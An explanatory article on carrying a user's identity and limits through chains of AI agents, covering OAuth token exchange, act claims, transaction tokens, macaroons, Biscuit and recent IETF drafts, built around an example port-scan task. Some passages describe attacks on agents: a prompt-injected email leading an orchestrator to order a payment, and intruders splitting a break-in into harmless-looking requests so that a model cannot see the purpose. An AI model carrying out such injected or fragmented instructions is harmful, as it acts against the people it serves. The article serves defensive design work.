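# Propagating principal identity and authorization through multi-agent delegation chains

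## What is a principal, and what goes missing when agents divide a task?

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes actions, such as calling a tool or another agent, to complete a task. A person sets the task, and the agent may delegate parts of it to other agents. Propagating identity and authorization means passing information along with each part, above all who asked for the work and what that person allowed. Many current systems lose this information, so the service that finally acts may receive a valid credential and an instruction but nothing that identifies the person who set the task. Standards bodies, companies and researchers have proposed ways to attach the information so that the receiver can check it.

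The word "principal" comes from computer security. In their 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder defined it as the entity that receives authorizations in a computer system, and "thus the unit of accountability". Under this definition, whoever holds a permission answers for its use. But with agents, a program can hold the permission while the person who wanted the job done never touches the system. Some writers therefore use the word more broadly. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) count five layers of principal, from the human user down through the deploying organisation and the agents to the tool itself. A narrower definition fits the question of who is accountable for a task: the principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an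 agent acts.

### Ana's chain

Suppose Ana asks a planning agent to test her company's web server for weaknesses. The planner is an orchestrator, a program that divides a task, and the agents that receive the parts are subagents. The planner asks one subagent, a scanning agent, to find out which of the server's ports (numbered entrances for network connections) are open. The scanning agent calls a tool, a port scanner that an outside firm runs as an online service. The scanner probes the server and returns a list of open ports.

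The sequence from Ana to the scanner service is a delegation chain, and its first party, here Ana, is the root. The scanner service is the relying party, which receives a credential from the scanning agent and must use it to decide whether to accept the request. Ana is allowed to order the test only because her employer lets her, so one could equally treat the company as the root.

Real delegation chains branch. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) sketches a single user request that fans out to three subagents, any of which may delegate further. This is an Internet-Draft, a working document that individuals submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards.

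### Four questions about one request

When the scan request arrives, the scanner service could want to know four things.

| Question | Usual name | Answer in Ana's chain |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking? | Authentication | The scanning agent, for Ana |
| What may they do? | Authorization | Scan the ports of one web server |
| What is the task for? | Purpose | A security test that the owner wants |
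| Who answers for the result? | Accountability | Ana, her company or the maker of an agent, depending on what went wrong |

Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) put four separate questions to the public in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, written for the US standards agency NIST. They asked how to identify and authenticate agents, how an agent proves its authority for a specific action, how it might convey the intent of that action, and how to bind the action back to a human's authorization. People often confuse these questions, and a system that answers one can look as if it had answered all four. All four were open in February 2026.

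Authenticating the scanning agent does not show the scanner service whether the agent may scan this server, why anyone wants the scan, or who is responsible if the server crashes. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (South, 2025), authenticating an agent that acts for someone takes two checks. One confirms that the software is the agent it claims to be, and the other confirms who the human user is and that the user intends to delegate.

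Authorization can also exist without identity. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a "capability" as an unforgeable ticket that proves its presenter may access a named object. A ticket to scan Ana's web server until Friday would prove that the scan is permitted without identifying anyone. Flanagan (2026) draws the same distinction in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*: knowing which software makes a request reveals little about whether to allow it, and a service can establish an agent's authority without learning who granted it.

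Neither the name nor the ticket shows the purpose. A port scan is the first step in a security test and in many break-ins. Surapani and colleagues make the general point with a permission called "files.read", which lets a program read files but doesn't specify the task, the permitted recipients or when the work is finished. Conversely, if the planner writes "routine test for the server's owner" in its message, the scanner service has a stated purpose, but anyone could have typed those words.

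Accountability may rest on a contract. If Ana's company has agreed to answer for every scan run on its account, the scanner firm knows whom to pursue for damage, even though it has never heard of Ana and cannot tell whether she had permission to order the scan. Accountability can also remain unsettled after the other questions have been answered. In an example from Kühlewind and Birkholz, a user asks for a cheap flight, the user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, and that agent contacts an airline's. The user ends up with a business-class ticket they cannot cancel. Even if each agent identified itself properly and had permission to book, the user cannot establish which one was at fault, and so does not know whom to ask for a refund.

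### Signatures and tokens

A relying party seldom deals with the principal directly. It receives data instead, and can use digital signatures to tell whether that data is genuine or invented. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, one kept secret and the other published. Software combines the secret key with a message to produce a signature, which anyone can check against the message using the public key. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this text, but it doesn't show that the text is true or that the signer was entitled to use the key.

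A token is a piece of data that a program presents to show what it may do. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an IETF standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes security tokens as a way to share identity and security information between systems. Issuers usually sign tokens so that nobody can alter them unnoticed, and sometimes encrypt them so that outsiders cannot read them. In Ana's case, the company's login server might issue a token with four statements, called claims: the user is Ana, the target is the web server, the permitted action is a port scan, and the permission ends at six o'clock. The scanner service checks the signature against the login server's public key and then reads the claims.

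According to NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*, simple "bearer" tokens and API keys (fixed passwords) do not prove identity, because any person or program that obtains one can present it. Some systems add proof of possession, a check that the presenter also holds a secret key tied to the token.

### Impersonation and delegation

The scanner's log records different information about Ana depending on whose credential the agent uses. Jones and colleagues distinguish impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, A receives B's rights within some setting and is indistinguishable from B to the receiving service there. Under delegation, A keeps a separate identity and is identified to the receiving service as B's representative.

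If Ana gives the planner her password and the planner shares it with the scanning agent, the log will look as though Ana ran the scan herself. If the server then crashes, nobody can tell from that entry whether Ana or an agent made the mistake. South calls the result "a black hole for accountability and forensics". Under delegation, the entry names both Ana and the scanning agent. Yet NIST reports that people now routinely give agents their personal and work credentials, and that many run agents under their own accounts on their own machines, which gives the agents both the user's identity and broad access.

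Those two problems can be solved separately. Jones and colleagues allow for impersonation limited in scope, in time or to a single use. Such a token could confine the scanning agent to one server for ten minutes, but the log would still name only Ana. A delegation token that names only the two ends of the chain also leaves a gap, because it omits the planner, which chose the wording of the instruction.

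The opposite loss occurs when the subagent uses only its own credential. Surapani and colleagues describe an orchestrator that summarises the user's task and passes a partial description to the subagent, which then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the running software rather than the user. The service has authenticated its caller correctly, but the action is no longer linked to the permission Ana gave.

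### The confused deputy

A chain can also fail when every credential in it is genuine. The classic account is Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a lightly altered story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time in the 1970s. Customers ran a compiler and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also gathered usage statistics, and Tymshare's staff had given it permission to write to any file in its home directory so that it could save them. The billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

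Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler drawing authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the licence it held, with no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. This is the confused deputy problem, in which someone who lacks authority can use a program that legitimately has it. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until someone added the licence. Making the compiler refuse to write to the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed, and making it refuse the whole directory would have blocked users with a legitimate reason to write there.

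Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities. The customer would give the compiler a single unforgeable reference that both identifies the output file and grants the right to write to it. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no reference to it to give the compiler.

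Ana's company could easily repeat Tymshare's mistake. Many employees use the scanning agent, so the company gives it a standing credential for every server it owns. A contractor who is allowed to test only the web server asks the planner for a scan of the payroll server. The scanning agent presents its own credential and the scanner service accepts it, so the contractor gets the scan without forging or stealing anything. A token that named the contractor would help only if someone checked the contractor's rights as well as the agent's.

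Agents make the problem harder than it was for the compiler. Surapani and colleagues give three reasons: a model's choice of action depends on its prompt and is probabilistic, authority is spread over people, organisations and several programs, and the hostile request can arrive inside a document or an email. In their example, a user authorizes an orchestrator to summarise invoices from an inbox. One message contains text that requests a payment, an attack known as prompt injection. The orchestrator drops the read-only limit when it passes the request to a finance subagent, and the payment service executes it because the credential is valid. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), proposes treating prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy", since language models have no built-in separation between instructions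 and data. Hardy's compiler had separate code for its two kinds of output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each, but a model receives Ana's request and a stranger's email as one stream of text, with no separate place to attach authority to each.

### What division removes

Subagents usually start with little context. In Anthropic's agent software, a subagent receives only a text prompt from its parent, without the parent's conversation, unless it is a copy of the parent called a fork. This is reasonable, since an agent that lists open ports can do its job without knowing Ana's name.

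Ana's planner might send out four such prompts: list the open ports at this address, identify the software behind one of them, look up known flaws in that version, and write a short program to check for one of those flaws. Administrators do each of these things every week. An intruder's planner could send the same four prompts, and a model that receives only one of them could not tell from the text whose planner sent it. Dividing Ana's task removes this context as a side effect, but intruders can divide a task in order to remove it, as the operators of a 2025 espionage campaign did when they broke an attack into small requests for Anthropic's Claude.

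Limits on single calls do not restrict the combined effect of several calls. Surapani and colleagues compare this to an old database problem, in which a series of permitted queries can together expose a protected record. With agents, one permitted step may read a sensitive file and another may send an email. The reviewers think the comparison holds in principle but warn that the database remedies, such as auditing queries and adding noise to the answers, do not carry over to agents that combine many tools.

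The proposals therefore aim to attach verified facts about the principal, its permission and its purpose to each fragment, so that the receiver regains the information lost when the task was divided. South wants the service at the end of a chain to be able to verify the whole path back to the original user at the time of the request. Kühlewind and Birkholz instead link intent, delegation, authorization and execution so that an auditor can reconstruct events afterwards, and they leave real-time blocking out of scope. Their approach is a good deal less useful to a victim, since an audit trail does not stop a scan.

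There is still little agreement. Surapani and colleagues find that early proposals for chains of agents converge on preserving the chain and narrowing authority at each step, but they call this a design intuition shared by a few sources, not a consensus. At the IETF's San Francisco meeting in November 2026, participants in a session on auditing agents were still discussing the scope and charter of possible work, and the agenda ruled out presentations of specific solutions.

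Linking agents' requests to a person also creates a privacy risk. Flanagan points out that records of agents' work may reveal a person's goals and constraints as well as their actions. For example, a traveller's agent might need to find a flight that suits a medical condition and gets the traveller to a job interview without their current employer finding out. No single company involved needs all of these facts, but identifiers that link the requests could let someone combine them.

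Ana and the intruder pose different problems for the same delegation system. Ana's company wants true facts to reach the scanner service, so the problem is keeping them intact through each handover. When an intruder starts the chain, the intruder supplies the facts, so the scanner service can rely on them only if someone checked them before signing.

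## How do login and authorization standards record who is acting for whom?

In many companies, a login server checks and signs such facts, and its tokens follow OAuth 2.0, an IETF standard that lets a program use a person's account at another service without learning their password. When someone lets a scheduling app read their calendar, the user is the person who controls the account, and the client is the app that wants access. The authorization server asks the user to log in and approve, then issues an access token to the client. The resource server holds the calendar and accepts or rejects the token. In Ana's chain, the planner is a client, her company's login server is the authorization server, and the scanner service is the resource server. A companion standard, OpenID Connect, adds an ID token that tells the client who logged in.

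*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South, Samuele Marro and colleagues, is the academic starting point for applying these standards to agents. It extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect instead of introducing a new system. Its architecture uses three tokens: the usual ID token for the user, a token that describes the agent, and a delegation token that links the two and sets out what the agent may do. The paper also proposes translating permissions written in ordinary language into access rules that auditors can inspect. The three tokens describe a single delegation from a user to an agent, such as Ana's to the planner. The usual tool for the planner's handover to the scanning agent predates today's AI agents.

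### Exchanging one token for another

The IETF published the Token Exchange standard by Jones and colleagues as RFC 8693 in January 2020. It lets a program that has received a token exchange it at the authorization server for a new one that suits the next service.

Suppose the planner calls the scanning agent and presents a token that names Ana as the user and the planner as the program acting for her. The scanning agent now needs a token for the scanner service, so it sends the company's login server a request with these main parts:

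| Parameter | Required? | Content in Ana's chain |
|---|---|---|
| grant_type | Yes | A fixed value that marks the request as a token exchange |
| subject_token | Yes | The planner's token, which identifies Ana |
| actor_token | No | The scanning agent's own token, which identifies the agent |
| audience or resource | No | The scanner service |
| scope | No | A port scan of the web server |

In an appendix, Jones and colleagues note that delegation is impossible with a subject_token alone. If the scanning agent doesn't also send its own token as the optional actor_token, it can obtain at most an impersonation token, and the scanner's log will name only Ana.

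The login server validates both tokens and then applies the company's rules about who may act for whom. The planner's token may contain a may_act claim, which names a party allowed to act for the token's subject. If the claim names the scanning agent, the server can use that as grounds to approve the exchange. This works best when the company knows in advance which subagents the planner will use.

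The server should also authenticate the program making the request, although the standard leaves this to each deployment. Jones and colleagues warn that without this check, anyone who holds a stolen token can trade it for other tokens.

If the request succeeds, the server returns the new token with its type and usually its lifetime in seconds. It must also state the token's scope if it differs from what the agent requested.

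### The token at the second hop

The new token would typically be a JSON Web Token (JWT), which is a signed list of named claims. Without its signature, the scanning agent's token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "login.company.example",
  "aud": "scanner.example",
  "exp": 1796148000,
  "sub": "ana@company.example",
  "scope": "scan:web-server",
  "act": {
    "sub": "scanning-agent.company.example",
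    "act": {
      "sub": "planner.company.example"
    }
  }
}
```

The first line, iss, names the issuer, whose public key the scanner service uses to check the signature. The aud line names the audience, the one service that should accept this token. The exp line gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 18:00 UTC on 1 December 2026. The sub line names the subject, Ana, and the scope line gives the permitted action in a vocabulary that the company and the scanner firm have agreed on.

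The two act claims record the delegation. The outer one names the current actor, the scanning agent, and the inner one names the planner, which acted before it. If the scanning agent passed the work to a third agent, the next token would name that agent in the outermost act claim and nest the other two one level deeper.

An act claim only identifies an actor. Jones and colleagues exclude expiry times and audiences from it, because those claims apply to the token as a whole. The example therefore doesn't show whether Ana originally gave the planner permission to scan one server or fifty.

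The standard also requires a service to consider only the top-level claims and the current actor when making access decisions. Earlier actors, named in the nested claims, are "informational only". If an attacker has taken over the planner, the scanner service can read the planner's name in the token but cannot refuse the request on that ground if it follows the standard. The company's login server has to stop the request by refusing the exchange. The nested claims are more useful to an investigator afterwards than to the service at the time, which falls short of the aim in South's white paper of verifying the whole path when a request arrives.

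Revoking a token doesn't necessarily stop work further down the chain. According to Jones and colleagues, exchanging one token for another creates no tight link between them. If the company revokes the planner's token, the scanning agent's token may remain valid until it expires. A login server can pass revocations along, but the standard doesn't require it to.

### Proving possession of a key

Everything described so far works with bearer tokens, which anyone who copies them can use. OAuth has two established ways to tie a token to a secret key.

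One is DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession. The scanning agent creates a key pair, and the login server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With every call, the agent signs a short statement containing the request type and destination address. The scanner service checks the signature and confirms that the key matches the fingerprint. Someone who copies the token from a log file cannot sign a new statement, because the private key never left the agent.

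The other is mutual TLS. TLS is the protocol that encrypts ordinary web connections, and normally only the server presents a certificate to prove its identity. In mutual TLS, the client presents one too, and the service checks that it matches the certificate the login server tied the token to.

Both methods make the exchange at each hop more important, because the scanning agent can't use a token tied to the planner's key at the scanner service and needs one tied to its own key. But neither method shows that the agent is doing what Ana wanted. A scanning agent redirected by text in a malicious email will still sign its requests with the right key.

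*OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) recommends tying tokens to keys but acknowledges that bearer tokens are still the most common kind in use.

### Crossing from one organisation to another

The example token assumes that the scanner firm accepts tokens straight from the login server of Ana's company. Many firms accept only tokens from their own authorization server. Schwenkschuster and colleagues combine Token Exchange with an older OAuth standard to cross that boundary, a pattern they call identity chaining. In Ana's case it would take six steps:

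1. The scanning agent finds out which authorization server protects the scanner service.
2. It asks its own company's login server to exchange its token for a grant, a signed JWT addressed to the scanner firm's server.
3. The login server applies the company's policy and returns the grant.
4. The agent presents the grant to the scanner firm's server.
5. That server checks the signature against the company's public key and issues an access token of its own.
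6. The agent calls the scanner service with the new token.

The fifth step works only if the scanner firm already trusts the company's key. That is a reasonable assumption for firms with a contract, but if an agent discovers a new service during a task, that service may not already trust the key.

Either authorization server may change the claims, and Schwenkschuster and colleagues give good reasons for doing so. The same person may be "johndoe" in one organisation and "doe.john" in the other. A bank might tell a payment company a customer's transaction limit but withhold the type of account. A server can remove write permission from a developer who only needs to read data. However, the specification does not define a format for the claims that cross the boundary. The company's server could leave the planner out of the grant for privacy reasons, and the scanner firm could not then tell from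 the grant that another agent had been involved.

The grant is a bearer token, so a thief could present it to the scanner firm's server. The draft suggests defences such as short lifetimes, single use and client authentication. It also advises the second server against issuing refresh tokens, which a client can use to obtain new access tokens later. With a refresh token, the scanning agent could keep its access to the scanner after Ana had logged out or her company had withdrawn her permission.

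### Keeping the facts fixed inside one organisation

At the scanner firm, several internal programs may handle the request. For example, a gateway might receive it and pass it to a scheduler, which instructs a machine to send the probes. An attacker who controls the scheduler could give that machine a different target from the one Ana's company authorized.

*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) addresses this problem within a single trust domain, a group of systems under common security controls. The gateway exchanges the incoming access token for a transaction token, which is signed by a special service and lasts minutes at most. Each program that handles the request must pass the token on unmodified. The token contains the principal, a unique transaction number, the scope and, ideally, the details that must stay constant, such as an order to buy 100 Microsoft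 shares in the draft's example. In Ana's case, those details would be the web server's address, so the machine that sends the probes could compare its instructions with the signed address.

Tulshibagwale and colleagues concede that a transaction token does not resist replay, in which an attacker captures the token and presents it again. A program can keep a list of transaction numbers and reject repeats, but this is difficult when many copies of the program run without shared memory. The token also does not authenticate the program that presents it, so the program has to prove its identity separately.

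Agents fit awkwardly into this design, because each agent may add context or need less authority than the one before it. The base draft allows replacement tokens, which may narrow the permitted actions but must not expand them or change the principal. A replacement must also preserve the list of programs that asked for earlier versions, though the draft doesn't specify how.

*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) builds on this by having the token service replace the token whenever work passes from one agent to another. Each time, the service updates a new claim, `agentic_ctx`, with the number of hops, the current agent and the agent that started the chain. The `sub` and `act` claims stay fixed. In a Token Exchange token, the outer `act` claim names the agent acting now, but in Raut's design it names the agent that obtained the original access token. A program that read only `act` would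 therefore identify the scanning agent in a Token Exchange token and the planner in Raut's.

If an agent starts work on its own, for example on a schedule, Raut's sub claim typically names the agent itself. The token then contains no human principal, and the company needs other records to find out who set the agent up.

### Recording the limits at each handover

*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, a June 2026 proposal by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, identifies and addresses three gaps in the existing standards. First, nested act claims identify the actors but not the limits that applied at each hop, so the scanner service can see the final scope but not whether an agent along the way narrowed or widened it. Second, the authorization server writes all the nested claims itself, and the delegating agent signs nothing that could later prove it agreed. Third, the standards have no way to pause a handover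 and ask the user for consent.

Their remedy is a second claim, delegation_chain, which sits beside act in the same token. It is a list with one record for each handover between agents, newest first. The record for the planner's handover to the scanning agent would have these fields:

| Field | Content in Ana's chain | Status |
|---|---|---|
| delegator_id | The planner | Required |
| delegatee_id | The scanning agent | Required |
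| delegation_timestamp | When the login server authorized the handover | Required |
| scope | A port scan of the web server | Optional |
| delegated_policy | A rule that software can enforce, such as a list of permitted ports | Optional |
| operation_summary | A short description for human readers | Optional |
| root_evidence_ref | A pointer to the record of Ana's consent | Depends on the deployment |
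| delegator_signature | The planner's signature over the fields above | Recommended |
| as_signature | The login server's signature over the same fields | Required |

The planner, not the scanning agent, starts the exchange by sending the login server its own token and the name of the agent that should receive the work. If the server requires Ana's approval, the planner opens a page in her browser where she can review the handover, then repeats its request once she has agreed. Liu and colleagues recommend requiring approval when an agent is new to the user, when the operation is risky, or when the work moves to another organisation without a prior agreement that covers it. The server then checks that Ana gave any approval it required, that the planner's token is valid and permits delegation, that the requested scope is no wider than the planner's own, and that the scanning agent is genuine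 and active. If these checks pass, the server signs the record and issues a token to the scanning agent. Every handover needs the server, whereas some other token formats let an agent narrow its own authority offline.

The scanner service now also verifies the server's signature on each record and confirms that the agent that received the work in one record is the one that passed it on in the next. If the issuer has revoked the identity of any agent in the chain, the whole chain is invalid. This reverses the effect of the older rule about earlier actors. A service that discovers the planner's revocation would now have to reject the scan, even though the scanning agent's own credentials are valid.

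With both signatures, the planner cannot easily deny a handover it signed, and an attacker who controls the login server cannot forge one without the planner's key. But the planner's signature is only recommended, and without it, anyone relying on the record must again trust the login server.

The optional fields also weaken the remedy for the first gap. Liu and colleagues require the service to confirm that the scope never grew from one token to the next, but allow records that omit the scope. The scanner service normally receives only the last token, so if the earlier records omit the scope, it can't make this check and must rely on the login server to have done so.

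Even with the two signatures, Ana's place in the chain is also less secure than it appears. The records begin when the planner hands work to another agent, so they do not include the permission Ana gave the planner. The planner does not sign any field that names her directly. The link back to her depends on the pointer to her consent, if the company uses one, and on the login server's signature over the whole token. A compromised server could therefore try to place a genuine planner signature in a token that names another employee, and a service could detect this only by following the pointer.

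Long chains can also exceed the size limits on web headers. Each record adds roughly 500 to 1,000 bytes, so five hops add 2.5 to 5 kilobytes, and many web proxies reject headers above 8 kilobytes. Liu and colleagues suggest a maximum of five hops, or a short reference to a chain that the login server stores. This version of the draft also covers only linear chains. If Ana's planner asked two agents to examine the server and a third to combine their findings, two chains would lead to the third agent, and the draft has no rule for joining them.

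### What was settled by late 2026

These texts differ greatly in standing. An IETF working group may adopt an individual's draft and revise it until the group's members broadly agree. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG) then decides whether to approve it. If the IESG approves the draft, an editor prepares it for publication as an RFC.

| Mechanism | Text | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Token Exchange, with act and may_act | Jones and colleagues | Published standard since 2020 |
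| Mutual TLS and DPoP | RFC 8705 and RFC 9449 | Published standards since 2020 and 2023 |
| Identity chaining | Schwenkschuster and colleagues | In the editor's queue in August 2026 |
| Transaction tokens | Tulshibagwale and colleagues | Working-group agreement by August 2026, with submission to the IESG planned for December |
| Transaction tokens for agents | Raut | Individual draft of May 2026, with a stated expiry date of 23 November |
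| The delegation_chain claim | Liu and colleagues | Individual draft of June 2026, with a stated expiry date of 8 December |

According to the IETF's summary for the approval vote, identity chaining has strong support in the working group and many implementations, including version 26.5 of Keycloak, an open-source login server. The parts written specifically for chains of agents have no comparable backing.

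Other proposals compete with these drafts. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define six ways to record a chain, which differ partly in how much of the path they disclose. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes one consistent form of the act claim for access tokens, cross-domain grants and transaction tokens, which could remove the kind of conflict that Raut's draft creates. A companion proposal, *OAuth Actor Receipts*, focuses on trust in the issuer. Unless earlier hops left independently signed evidence, a service must trust the latest token issuer to have preserved the chain faithfully. This trust matters most after a request has crossed between organisations. Liu and colleagues' draft is inconsistent on this point: one passage has services check each record with the key of the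 server that issued it, while another has the receiving organisation's server sign the earlier records again.

*OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a series of online OAuth working group meetings in September, with more planned for October, about whether OAuth still suits software that acts with less direct human involvement. The meeting on 14 September dealt with a new form of proof of possession based on HTTP Message Signatures, a standard method for signing chosen parts of a web request. A DPoP statement covers the type of request and its address but not its contents. It could prove that the scanning agent contacted the scanner service, but if the server to be scanned was named only in the request body, it could not prove which server that was. A message signature can cover the body as well. Flanagan cautions that the proposals were at different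 stages and that the group's discussion did not make any of them a standard.

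## How can each agent pass on less authority than it received?

Signing a request can fix the target of one scan, but the planner also needs to limit every other request that the scanning agent could make. Attenuation means narrowing the scope at a handover so that the receiver holds no more authority than the sender. If Scope(i) stands for everything that the token at hop i permits, including the hours when it is valid, each handover must satisfy this rule:

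Scope(i+1) ⊆ Scope(i)

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in or equal to". If the rule holds at every hop, the last agent has no authority beyond what Ana gave the planner, however long the chain is.

Suppose the planner may list open ports, identify the software behind them and test for a known flaw. It may do so on two hosts, the web server and a test copy of it, for eight hours from 10:00. The scanning agent only has to list the web server's ports and should finish by 11:00, so its scope should cover just one of the planner's six combinations of action and host, for one hour.

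Recording the delegation chain does not enforce the rule that each agent must pass on less authority than it received. If the planner hands over a token for fifty hosts, which exceeds its own authority, the issuer can record this accurately and the scan will still go ahead unless some program compares the two scopes and refuses. Token Exchange leaves that comparison to the authorization server, so every handover depends on reaching it. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, requires that the service that finally acts be able to verify the rule at every hop without contacting an authorization server.

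### Macaroons

Ways to narrow a token offline are older than today's agents. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced the best-known one, a token called a macaroon, which was designed for cloud services. It uses a message authentication code (MAC), a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short tag. Anyone with the key can check a tag by recomputing it, but nobody else can produce the right tag for a new message or work out the key from a tag.

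The service that will receive the requests issues the first macaroon, so in Ana's case the issuer is the scanner firm and not her company's login server. The firm chooses a secret key K and an identifier that lets it find K again, and computes a first tag from them. Each restriction, or "caveat", then goes into a new tag, with the previous tag as the key:

```
T0 = MAC(K,  "grant-207")
T1 = MAC(T0, "action is list-ports, identify-software or test-flaw")
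T2 = MAC(T1, "host is web or test-copy")
T3 = MAC(T2, "time is before 18:00")
```

The planner receives the identifier, the three caveats and T3, but not K or the earlier tags. To narrow the macaroon for the scanning agent, it continues the chain:

```
T4 = MAC(T3, "action is list-ports")
T5 = MAC(T4, "host is web")
T6 = MAC(T5, "time is before 11:00")
```

It sends the scanning agent the identifier, all six caveats and T6, and it has contacted nobody else to do so.

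The scanning agent holds T6, so it could add a seventh caveat, but it cannot remove the 11:00 limit. The correct tag for the shorter list is T5, the key that produced T6, so the agent would have to recover T5 from T6. It cannot change 11:00 to 17:00 either, because computing the new tag also requires T5. It can append "time is before 17:00", but this has no effect because the 11:00 caveat must still hold. These limits depend on the planner keeping T3 to itself, since an agent with T3 could start again from the planner's wider scope.

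When a request arrives, the scanner service finds K, recomputes the chain from the listed caveats, compares the last tag with the one in the macaroon and tests each caveat against the request:

| Request from the scanning agent | Tag | Caveats | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the web server's ports at 10:30 | Matches | All hold | Accept |
| List the test copy's ports at 10:30 | Matches | Host fails | Refuse |
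| List the web server's ports at 11:20 | Matches | Time fails | Refuse |
| The same at 11:20, with the last caveat deleted | Does not match | The other five hold | Refuse |

The method takes little compute. Birgisson and colleagues measured 2.8 microseconds for one MAC and 458 microseconds for a signature with RSA, an older public-key method. Their Python program verified a macaroon in about 96 microseconds.

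A caveat can also require proof from a third party. For example, the planner could require that Ana still be logged in at her company. It would choose a new key and encrypt one copy for the login server, together with the condition, and another for the scanner service under the current tag. If Ana is logged in, the login server uses the key to create a second macaroon as proof. The scanner service recovers the key from its own copy and uses it to check the proof. In the version that Birgisson and colleagues describe, the service never learns which user is behind the request. That protects Ana's privacy, but it also means that the chain can pass on her authority without her identity.

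### Biscuit and public verification

Checking a macaroon requires K, and anyone with K can create a macaroon with any caveats. So if the scanner firm lets a partner check its macaroons, the partner can also forge them. Birgisson and colleagues outlined a public-key variant that avoids this, but it was much slower at the time.

Biscuit is a token format of this kind. The source code of Eclipse Foundation's *biscuit-auth 6.0.0* describes a chain of signatures made with Ed25519, a digital signature method. Ana's company signs the token's first block, which contains a new public key, and gives the planner the matching private key. The planner adds a block containing its restrictions and another new public key, signs the block with the private key it received, and passes only the newest private key to the scanning agent. The scanning agent can add a block but cannot replace the planner's, because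 it never had the key used to sign that block. Restrictions are written as checks in Datalog, a logic language, and a request must pass all of them.

Any scanner firm that trusts the company's public key can now verify the token, but can't use that key to forge one. The Eclipse Foundation released Biscuit 6.0.0 in June 2025, and the project supports Rust, Java, Haskell, Python and JavaScript. The throwaway keys show that someone entitled to add a restriction added it, but not whether that was the planner.

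### Versions for agents

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) builds the Agent Identity Protocol on Biscuit and adds the missing names. The protocol's "invocation-bound capability token" starts with a block that identifies the person or system behind the task and sets the permitted actions, a spending limit, a maximum number of handovers and an expiry time. At each handover, the delegating agent adds a block that names both agents, narrows the scope and gives a reason. The last agent may add a block with the cost and a fingerprint of the result.

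Prakash tried six kinds of attack 100 times each, and the protocol rejected all 600 attempts. Another 100 attempts to widen a scope, raise a budget or extend an expiry time also failed. Ordinary signed JWTs stopped four of the six kinds of attack, all but handovers beyond the maximum and handovers with a blank reason. They have no rule against either, so the comparison mostly shows that the protocol has more rules. The rule on reasons is also weak, since any non-blank text satisfies it.

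The overhead is small. Each handover adds 340 to 380 bytes, and verifying a token with five handovers takes less than a millisecond. In ten live runs on one machine with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol took 2.35 milliseconds out of an average of 2.75 seconds, or 0.086%.

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, object that the protocol enforces its limits by evaluating rules at every call. They would sign an agent's limits into its credential at issuance, so that a badly configured policy further down the chain could not widen them. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because signatures also protect the limits in Prakash's token. And a signed limit has no effect at a service that fails to check it, which Prakash lists among the threats that the protocol cannot prevent. Zou and colleagues report no benchmarks for their design, so any advantage it has is unmeasured.

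Asor's draft keeps the JWTs that OAuth services already use. Old caveats stay in a macaroon automatically, whereas each of Asor's tokens restates its whole scope, so the service has to compare every child token with its parent. If the planner's token limits a scan to 1,000 ports and the scanning agent's token omits the limit, the service must refuse, because no limit means unlimited. The full check at the scanner service has eight steps:

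1. Verify the signature on every token, and verify the first one with a key the service already trusts.
2. Confirm that each child contains the correct hash (a short fingerprint) of its parent, so that nobody can attach it to a broader parent.
3. Check each token's position and the maximum length of the chain.
4. Compare each child's scope with its parent's.
5. Check that every token is currently valid and that no child expires after its parent.
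6. Confirm with a DPoP proof that the presenter holds the key tied to the last token.
7. Look up each token in a list of revoked tokens, where it refers to one.
8. Test the request against the last token's scope.

The first step doesn't specify whose key must sign a child token. If a service accepted any valid signature, someone who copied the planner's token could write a child token tied to their own key. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), another individual draft, prevents this. The authorization server ties the first token to the planner's key, and only that key can sign the scanning agent's token. The planner ties that second token to the scanning agent's key. The planner can also set the remaining number of handovers to zero, so that the scanning agent can use its token but not delegate further.

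Li and colleagues leave open how a service should compare application-specific permissions. Software can easily check that 11:00 is earlier than 18:00, but to check whether "list ports" falls within "basic security test", it needs definitions that Ana's company and the scanner firm share. A service that cannot determine whether one permission falls within another must reject the chain.

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) relies on a central policy engine instead. The agent requests a token before each tool call, and a gateway checks the token before passing the call on. When one agent delegates to another, the action and the resource must stay the same, the budget and lifetime may not grow, and the remaining number of handovers must fall. The planner therefore couldn't cut a three-action token down to one action. It would have to obtain a token for the port scan alone and delegate that. This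 is less flexible, but the gateway never has to check whether one action falls within another.

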